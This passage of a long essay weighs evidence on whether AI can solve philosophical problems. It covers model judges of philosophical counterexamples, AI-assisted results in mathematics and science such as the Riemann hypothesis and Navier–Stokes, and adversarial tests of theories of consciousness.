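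Meanwhile, the share of counterexamples that Opus 4.5 considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions didn't become more accurate after the second round, so the share probably fell because the models were running out of good objections, not because the definitions had fewer flaws. When a counterexample was invalid, another model then revised the definition to fix a problem that didn't exist.

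Opus 4.5 produced valid counterexamples 36% of the time, compared with 21% for the mixed group. But its success rate declined in the same way, from 69% in the first round to between 17% and 30% in the last five. Letting it see all the previous definitions and counterexamples made almost no difference.

Some definitions repeatedly gained and lost the same requirement. The requirement that an expert must understand principles, and not just know a lot, was added and dropped around four times in each run. By contrast, nearly every run on forgiveness included giving up resentment. Some concepts may have been easier for the models because philosophers have written so much about them, as Drucker and Mahowald suggest for lying, consent and knowledge. Some concepts may also have no good definition. Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities.

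The experiment's main limitation is that it had no human comparison. Philosophers have improved their theories of causation over decades, but the experiment didn't test whether people could improve a definition over 50 quick rounds. They too might end up with a 95-word definition that is no better than the one they started with. Another limitation is that a model judged the definitions' accuracy.

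### How far to trust a model judge

Drucker and Mahowald compared Opus 4.5's judgments with their own and those of three philosophy graduate students. All five people judged the same 60 counterexamples, for a total of 300 human judgments. Opus judged each counterexample once, so comparing it with every rater counts each of its judgments five times.

The humans accepted 96 of the 300 counterexamples (32%), and Opus accepted 180 (60%). They disagreed on 108. In 96 of those cases, Opus accepted the counterexample and the human rejected it, and in the other 12 the human accepted it and Opus rejected it.

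| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepted | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Human rejected | 96 | 108 | 204 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

Human raters agreed with Opus on 84 of the 180 counterexamples it accepted (47%) and 108 of the 120 it rejected (90%). So Opus looks much more useful for ruling out bad counterexamples than for confirming good ones.

But the human raters often disagreed with one another too. The published agreement rates imply that when one rater accepted a counterexample, another also accepted it only about 49% of the time, close to the 47% for Opus. By this standard, an acceptance from Opus was nearly as informative as one from a philosopher. After adjusting for chance agreement, Opus agreed with individual raters slightly better than they agreed with each other, averaging 0.33 versus 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

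Opus was far too lenient, accepting nearly twice as many counterexamples as the average person, so Drucker and Mahowald treat its validity rates as upper bounds. A judge like this could still give researchers some help in deciding which of two counterexamples is better. It would be less suitable for rewarding a model for every valid counterexample, because more than half of the rewards would go to cases that a given philosopher would probably reject. The same leniency could spread if each generation of AI grades the next.

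One disagreement was about a counterexample that called children's make-believe with no fixed rules a game, although the definition implied it wasn't one. Four of the five humans rejected the counterexample. Opus accepted it and appealed to developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. An appeal to experts would earn no credit under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, but ordinary usage does seem relevant to what "game" means. It's not obvious to me that the four humans were right, and the fifth conceded that calling it a game was plausible.

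Researchers in other fields have similar problems with model judges. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a way to check such judges on scientific papers written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each AI-written paper follows up a human one, whose author criticises it without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers then measure how many of these criticisms the grading rubric covers and, for those it covers, how often the automated verdict matches the human author's.

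This distinction would be useful in philosophy. A model judge grading an essay on free will might miss that the essay uses "could have done otherwise" in two senses, or it might detect the ambiguity but wrongly rate it as harmless. A better checklist could help the judge detect the ambiguity, but it wouldn't fix the wrong rating.

### Finding causes

Most of the 20 definitions concerned everyday concepts. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, addressed the more traditional philosophical problem of what it means for one event to cause another.

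A simple theory says that one event causes another if and only if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Suppose a lifeguard rescues a swimmer while a colleague, who would otherwise have jumped in, stays in her chair. The lifeguard clearly caused the swimmer's survival, but the theory implies that she didn't, because the swimmer would have survived anyway.

Philosophers draw cases like this as neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for events and lines show which events trigger or block others. In the diagram for this case, C triggers D, which triggers E. A would have triggered E by another route, but C blocks that route. Vervoort and Nikolaev put 25 such diagrams into words and asked chatbots whether the final event happened and what caused it. In this case, the intuitive answer is that C, D or both caused E, but not A.

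They began with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, and added DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini in February 2025. They report that the chatbots could already identify causes correctly in cases that philosophers debate. This result is more encouraging than that of an earlier test by Jin and colleagues, in which language models, including GPT-4, did no better than guessing when they had to infer causes from a list of correlations. The two tests require different skills, because the neuron diagrams show exactly what triggers what, while a model given only correlations has to work that out.

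Vervoort and Nikolaev present the result as a proof of concept rather than a large statistical study, and there are good reasons to be careful with it. The answers they publish for GPT-4 come from a single run of less than an hour, though they say its answers were fairly stable over time. Many of the cases come from a well-known 2013 book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, which may have been in the models' training data, although some of the diagrams are new variations.

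Vervoort and Nikolaev also supplied part of the answer key, using their own intuitions for the diagrams that Paul and Hall don't discuss. For the others, the correct answer is the one Paul and Hall consider intuitive. Vervoort and Nikolaev then wrote a new definition of causation that gives the same answers as the key for all the diagrams. They say they needed it to check the chatbots, and that it covers more cases than any earlier definition they know of, though not every case in the literature.

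So the AI contributed to the new theory mainly by giving two people a reason to write it. That could still be valuable, but the AI didn't solve the problem of causation.

Vervoort goes further in a later book, arguing that AI could solve "smaller" philosophical problems, such as causation and free will, if not the meaning of life. This is according to Laas in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, an Estonian radio commentary on automating philosophy. The method is to map the existing solutions and then look for a consistent theory that solves as many connected problems as possible. For example, a theory of causation should fit both science and the intuition that people are responsible for what they freely choose. Vervoort thinks language models already map existing solutions very well and will gradually do more of the work of building theories.

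Laas replies that solving problems is only part of philosophy. Socrates made people doubt what they thought they knew, and Hegel offered a different way to understand the world. Laas allows that language models might do both within the limits of their training data, but considers it an open question whether one could found a new school of thought. He also thinks the source of an answer can matter. If Epicurus says that pleasure is the meaning of life, other mortals have some hope that his advice will work for them, because he speaks from the experience of having a body and living a mortal life, which ChatGPT lacks.

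This seems a fair point about how to live but a weak one about causation, because a good definition of causation would be just as good if it came from a machine. The problem with Vervoort's plan is that, like Strohmaier's bulk testing of theories, it might leave several viable theories. Philosophers have found it no easier to agree about free will than about the meaning of life, even though free will may be a smaller problem.

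### Asking models for their own views

Researchers have also given models surveys of philosophical views. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how David Freeborn, a professor at its London campus, gave the 2020 PhilPapers survey to various models. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (2026) compared seven models with 277 philosophers and found less disagreement in the models' answers than in the philosophers'.

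That extra agreement is not evidence of progress. Suppose a model had learned only which answer was most popular among human philosophers, and always gave that one. A thousand copies of it would all answer "physicalism", which only a bare majority of philosophers accept, without evaluating any arguments.

A survey of this kind could be more informative if models changed their answers for good reasons. To test this, researchers could show a model two objections to its view, one that experts had already rated as strong and one they had rated as weak, and see whether it responded more to the strong one. A model would fail the test if it gave in to both objections or ignored both. Researchers could start with the critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset.

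### A competition for AI essays

The *AI Philosophy Competition* is a more direct test of whether AI can write good philosophy. Each entrant can submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic. AI must do most of the writing, though the rules allow some human guidance, and entrants must explain how they produced each essay. The judges include well-known philosophers such as David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and John Hawthorne. The prizes are $6,000 for the top three essays and another $5,000 for creative methods. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

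An excellent winning essay would show that AI can contribute to good philosophy essays, but not that it can do so reliably. If only one AI essay in a hundred were excellent, someone who generated 300 would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one, but they would then need the philosophical skill to recognise it. Entrants' reports on their methods should help show how much of the work humans did, if they are honest.

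The judges will also know that they are reading AI essays, which could affect their opinions in either direction. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a small study in which 16 philosophers credited AI with originality in blind ratings but denied it philosophical standing in interviews. Mixing in some human essays without telling the judges would make the results much easier to interpret. A poor set of entries would be only weak evidence about what AI can do, because $3,000 is little incentive for the companies with the best models.

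### From good grades to true answers

A model that agrees with experts about arguments hasn't necessarily learned to find the truth. Suppose experts rank 85% of pairs of critiques correctly. A model that copied their rankings, mistakes included, would score 100% on their test, while a model that was always right would score 85%. Tests like these can show that a model is approaching the level of its graders, but above that level improvements count as errors.

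One way around this is to see whether experts change their minds after reading the model's reasons. Cooper did something like this when she double-checked most of her ratings for the 52 critiques with the best models' judgments in front of her. The difference between her ratings and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077, but she and her colleagues thought most of the benefit came from checking again rather than from the models. This would be worth repeating with current models, although a model might also change experts' minds by being persuasive and wrong.

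Grading arguments is also different from reaching a conclusion. After their discussions, Cooper and colleagues largely agreed about how strong one critique was, even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This supports their claim that people can grade arguments without first settling the question, but it also means that agreeing on the grades can leave them just as divided. Someone still has to weigh all the arguments together to reach a conclusion, and none of these tests measures whether an AI can do that.

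The disagreements that survived discussion are especially relevant to consciousness. One was over a critique of the claim that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it seems odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave the critique an overall score of 0.35, and the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They differed mainly about how compelling the comparison felt.

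Cooper and colleagues found this sort of disagreement less common than disagreement about what a text meant. It may be much more common in debates about the hard problem. The zombie argument depends heavily on whether zombies seem possible, and people who find them possible tend to believe in the hard problem already. If two graders disagree about that, a model can match one of them or give a score halfway between.

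## Cases of AI solving problems in mathematics and science

People or software can check a mathematical proof even if no person could have found it. Experts grading a philosophical argument, however, can only reward quality they know how to recognise. This difference is probably a large part of why AI has gone much further in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems helped answer several famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, which was settled in November.

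### Proposing, checking and revising

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, finds new algorithms by repeating a few steps:

1. People supply a starting solution and write a program that scores any proposed solution.
2. A language model reads some of the best solutions so far and proposes changes to their code.
3. The scoring program runs each new version and gives it a score.
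4. The system keeps the good versions, and the model tries to improve them further.

Most of the changes make the code worse or break it, but the scoring program discards those versions, and the rare improvements add up.

One of AlphaEvolve's results was a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 instead of 8, and using it twice gives a method for 4×4 matrices that takes 49. For matrices of complex numbers, nobody had found a better method of this kind until AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. The reduction compounds because a large matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block can be split again. After ten rounds of splitting, the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. People chose the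 problem and wrote the scoring program. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying out the 48 products.

The loop needs a reliable checker because nearly all the proposals are wrong. Suppose 100 out of a million proposals are correct. A checker that accepts 1% of the wrong ones would let through about 10,000 of them, so only about 1% of the accepted proposals would be correct. Generating more proposals wouldn't improve that ratio and can even worsen it, because a long search tends to find the checker's mistakes. For example, if the scoring program for matrices tolerated small rounding errors, the search might produce methods that are only approximately right.

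Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons why using Lean to check an AI's proof isn't circular, even though both are software. A language model is statistical, while Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, applies fixed logical rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

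### A disproof in discrete geometry

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. Points spaced 1 unit apart in a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A grid can do better if you pick a longer distance and then shrink the grid until that distance equals 1. For example, from a point well inside the grid, you can reach another point at distance 5 by going 5 steps along a row or column, or 3 steps one way and 4 the other. That gives each such point 12 partners instead of 4. Choosing distances that arise in more and more ways gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent slowly falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most mathematicians believed him for nearly 80 years.

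In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is greater than 0 and stays the same as n grows. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used known results to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists were familiar with these tools but were surprised that they had any connection to points in a plane.

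People chose the problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems for testing the model. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. So it had no loop like AlphaEvolve's around it, although its training may well have included rewards for correct answers. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

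Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who commented on the proof, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand discrete geometry better, because number theory turned out to be much more relevant to such problems than anyone had suspected. The proof is good evidence that an AI can find a connection that specialists missed, but weaker evidence that it can come up with new concepts, since the tools already existed.

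It isn't always clear how much of a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly. If so, the proofs could still be correct, but they would be weaker evidence that AI has ideas that people lack.

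### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians didn't know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly must always stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. Real water can't reach infinite speed, so such a "blow-up" would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem statement lists four ways to win the prize, two by proving that the motion always stays smooth and two by finding a blow-up, possibly with an outside force acting on the fluid.

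OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a blow-up with an outside force. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force drives it into a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, although the total energy stays finite.

About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the solution in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking a version in Lean. The agents working on this problem exchanged 2.7 million messages. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate that the work would have cost about $22 million at retail prices.

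OpenAI's researchers did a lot to steer the search. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

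They had started after hearing rumours about work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Buckmaster found the choice of a smooth outside force suspicious. According to Live Science, he said the ideas behind this strategy came from the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and almost nobody else he knew of was working on it. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. Either way, people had developed an important part of the strategy before the agents started.

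Lean accepted the formal proof, but that doesn't show that the paper OpenAI published alongside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give the example of an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factorised one is −1. When they asked a chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original was correct.

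Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. In another place, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

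The Clay Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. The result for the version with no outside force is less certain. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted an AI-assisted paper claiming a blow-up in that case too. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not yet released the numerical data file others need to check a key step.

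### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major question about which problems computers can solve efficiently. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published about one group of results for every 11 problems, but this isn't quite a success rate because the company chose which results were significant enough to publish.

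Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected two related papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher, since nobody could have read most of the manuscripts carefully by then. OpenAI had formalised many of the proofs in Lean and said that the rest might contain errors. A group of mathematicians it consulted about the release did not endorse the results.

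Three weeks later OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians had never shown that it is mathematically consistent. OpenAI showed its model's proof to a committee of five outside physicists, who checked that the statement in the Lean code matched the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. The committee published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the committee as admitting "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

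The proof does not address the other half of the problem, the mass gap, which is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle to that programme except its complexity, and thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He guesses that the mass gap is much further off, because there is no comparable work to build on. If he is right, this success came from doing an enormous amount of difficult work in a known direction. That would fit the argument from scale, for which Strohmaier cites the geometry disproof and AlphaEvolve, better than the hope that AI will find concepts people can't.

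### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann showed in 1859 that the spacing of the prime numbers depends on where the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so checking individual zeros could not prove the conjecture.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had found a proof. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. The code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis.

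Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, he says, "far outpaced" him. He was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and warned that his summary of them might make no sense. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, though it is hard to say how far Claude would have got alone.

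The proof's correctness is much less doubtful. People who work on Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, checked it within a day, and Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they confirmed:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
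- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and this version also passed. Having a checker made it much safer to shorten the proof this much, because it could confirm that nothing essential had been removed.

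People's understanding of the proof is far behind. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, on the Czech site Root.cz, describes one of the central ideas, which is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but also limited in size. This creates a conflict, much as a whole number divisible by 1,000 can't lie strictly between 0 and 1,000. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft explanation with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. Others have produced accounts of more than 1,000 pages, also largely with AI, but no one has completed an independent human review of them.

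Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI and that no human fully understood it yet. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, partly because it wrote the rules before anyone expected an AI to help.

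The case also doesn't show that the problem was beyond unaided humans. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. It takes a completely different approach. Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, considers it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't fit to submit. If the proof holds up, it would show that humans could solve the problem without AI, though AI solved it first.

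### Experiments and open-ended research

In the empirical sciences, researchers usually check ideas by experiment, so each round of proposing and checking takes longer. *Robin* (Ghareeb et al., 2025) describes an AI system of the same name built at FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation. Researchers asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After searching the literature, Robin proposed looking for drugs that help a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris. Researchers tested its suggestions on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs. The most promising was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Researchers did test Robin's prediction, but results in cells do not show that the drug works in patients.

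AI's role is harder to assess in a case from September 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. An experiment can show that an enzyme does what somebody claims, but not whose idea it was, which is what matters for judging whether AI could solve problems that people can't.

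Many research questions also have no single result to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly.

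Two case studies are too few to give a success rate, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, we would expect this pattern if agents learn best from clear feedback. A program either runs or crashes, but deciding which experiment would be convincing and what its results mean takes judgment. Philosophical work consists largely of this kind of judgment.

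### Whether good predictions require a theory

An AI might also predict something very well without finding the theory behind it. Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately, but Newton's law of gravity explained them, along with tides and falling apples.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity. They trained one on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned something like Newton's law should do this well, because the law gives the force directly, but this model did badly. When the researchers used software to find the formula that best matched its force predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. The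 model seemed to have learned a patchwork of rules that worked for predicting orbits but for little else.

This result is a good reason to be careful with an AI that predicts which brain states go with which experiences. Its predictions could be excellent even if it had no general principle connecting the two. But the result doesn't show that AI can't discover laws, because the model was small, was trained only on orbits, and wasn't rewarded for finding a simple explanation.

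Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a more direct test of theory-building. Developers would train a model only on text from before Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915, then see whether it could produce the theory. Shulman's version uses a cutoff of 1900 and has quantum mechanics as the target. It is meant to test whether an AI reasons well from little evidence, while the relativity version mainly tests whether it can invent the necessary concepts.

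The exact cutoff matters a lot. By 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had published a draft theory that already treated gravity as the geometry of space and time, but its equations were wrong. A model trained on everything up to 1914 could start from there, and would mostly have to do very hard mathematics. A 1906 cutoff would also remove Einstein's 1907 idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, so success would be far more impressive.

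The wording of the question also matters, because asking whether gravity could be the curvature of spacetime would give away most of the answer. It would be fairer to ask why Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy astronomers already knew about by 1915. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1915 than developers normally train on, so the model might just be bad at physics.

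Even in this test, people could check the model's answer, because they already know general relativity and could compare any rival theory with Mercury's orbit. A model that passed would have shown that it can build theories, which is the ability that solving the hard problem seems to require, but people would still have to work out whether its theory of consciousness was any good.

### What carries over to conceptual questions

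The ability to connect distant fields should carry over fairly well to philosophy. Erdős's problem was solved with tools from a part of mathematics that few geometers would have thought to use, and philosophical questions also often depend on several specialities. The ability to do difficult work at great scale should carry over too, at least where there is a programme to complete, as there was for Yang–Mills theory. The equivalent for the hard problem of consciousness is less obvious, because philosophers don't agree on which programme is promising.

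Disproofs are also encouraging, because one good counterexample can refute a philosophical theory, just as one construction refuted Erdős's conjecture. But software or specialists can confirm that a construction has enough pairs of points, while a philosophical counterexample usually depends on whether people share an intuition about it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This seems right, but most conceptual questions can't be definitely tested. Researchers could run the same loop with a model judge as the checker, but current judges are too lenient. Suppose a judge accepted 88% of good proposals and 47% of bad ones, roughly the rates for Claude Opus 4.5 in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment when measured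 against human raters' verdicts. If it screened 10,000 philosophical proposals, of which 100 were good, it would pass about 88 good ones and 4,650 bad ones. Fewer than 2% of the passing proposals would be good, compared with 1% before screening. Newer judges may do better, but they would have to be far more accurate to make a long search worthwhile.

Mathematicians had also agreed in advance on how to state the problems. Mathlib contained a vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it, and the Clay Institute had published four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2000. But nobody could write a statement of the hard problem of consciousness that both Chalmers and Frankish would accept, since Frankish thinks the usual statement assumes something false.

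People accepted the Riemann proof without yet understanding it because every step follows from three axioms that most mathematicians already use. Believing an AI's theory of consciousness might also require accepting an answer we don't yet understand, but philosophical arguments for surprising conclusions rarely have such widely accepted starting points.

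## What AI has added to consciousness research

Neuroscientists have proposed many theories of consciousness but have had trouble ruling any out. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (2021) counted 29 theories in 68 articles. *Comparing theories of consciousness* (Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues, 2021) found that most of the publications it surveyed focused on a single theory. AI could help researchers choose between theories in two ways. Machine-learning programs can find patterns in brain recordings that people can't see, and researchers can read and change the inner workings of language models.

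### Testing two theories against each other

Global workspace theory starts from the observation that specialised circuits do most of the brain's work unconsciously. It proposes that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that broadcasts it to the other circuits, so that the person can report it, reason about it and act on it. Its proponents give the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a central part in this process. Integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself as a whole. Its proponents measure this with a quantity called phi, which they expect to be highest towards the back of the brain.

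The many published studies supporting each camp were weaker evidence than they looked. In 2022 Yaron and colleagues released ConTraSt, a database of experiments on theories of consciousness, and found that researchers' choice of methods predicted which theory a study would support. For example, asking people to report what they see tends to engage the front of the brain, so a researcher who always used such tasks might keep finding support for workspace theory.

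The Cogitate collaboration tried to prevent this. Proponents of the two theories agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as a failure, then left data collection and analysis to neutral teams. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results.

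The 256 participants watched for particular targets among pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone could see the pictures clearly, so neither camp could blame a missing signal on a faint picture.

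| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | Mostly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both regions held information about its category, but the prefrontal cortex held little or none about its orientation |
| What happens while the picture is visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, but not information about orientation; the prefrontal cortex responded only when the picture appeared |
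| Which regions synchronise? | Regions at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and regions that recognise the picture, briefly | Neither pattern, on the measure chosen in advance |

The biggest problem for workspace theory was the lack of a second response when a picture disappeared. A person's experience changes at that moment, so the workspace should have updated. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted responses to both its appearance and its disappearance. The analysis did find that pattern in some visual areas, which suggests that it could have found it in the prefrontal cortex too.

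The biggest problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain, because the theory's proponents hold that a network's connections help determine what a person experiences. This result is a little less conclusive because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas. An exploratory analysis with a different measure found brief connections with the prefrontal cortex, as workspace theory predicts, but it deserves less weight because the two camps hadn't agreed on it beforehand.

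Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict, and the two camps interpreted the results differently. The dispute had already become bitter in 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a separate claim about where in the brain it applies. Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists can respond to bad results by changing the claim about the brain and keeping the core.

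*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements. Some rival theories also predict that the prefrontal cortex supplies what people see, so evidence about that region can't favor workspace theory over them. Even a clear result for one theory would have left the hard problem open. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have set out plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

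### Machine learning as an instrument

The first of Cogitate's three tests relied on pattern classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories. The researchers trained them to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object. They trained a classifier on trials in which these pictures were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials in which they were relevant, or the reverse. This made it harder for the classifier to succeed by detecting brain activity related more to the task than to the picture.

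The classifiers were right more than 95% of the time with data from electrodes at the back of the brain, and about 70% of the time with data from prefrontal electrodes, compared with 50% for guessing. After the researchers averaged groups of trials, the classifiers could also identify which of three ways a face was pointing with about 95% accuracy from the back of the brain, but they couldn't do so from the prefrontal electrodes. This is a problem for workspace theory, because the participants could see which way the faces pointed.

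A classifier shows only that information is available to an outside observer, not that the brain uses it or that the person experiences it. Proponents of integrated information theory care about how a network affects itself, so the two camps had agreed that this test wouldn't be critical for that theory.

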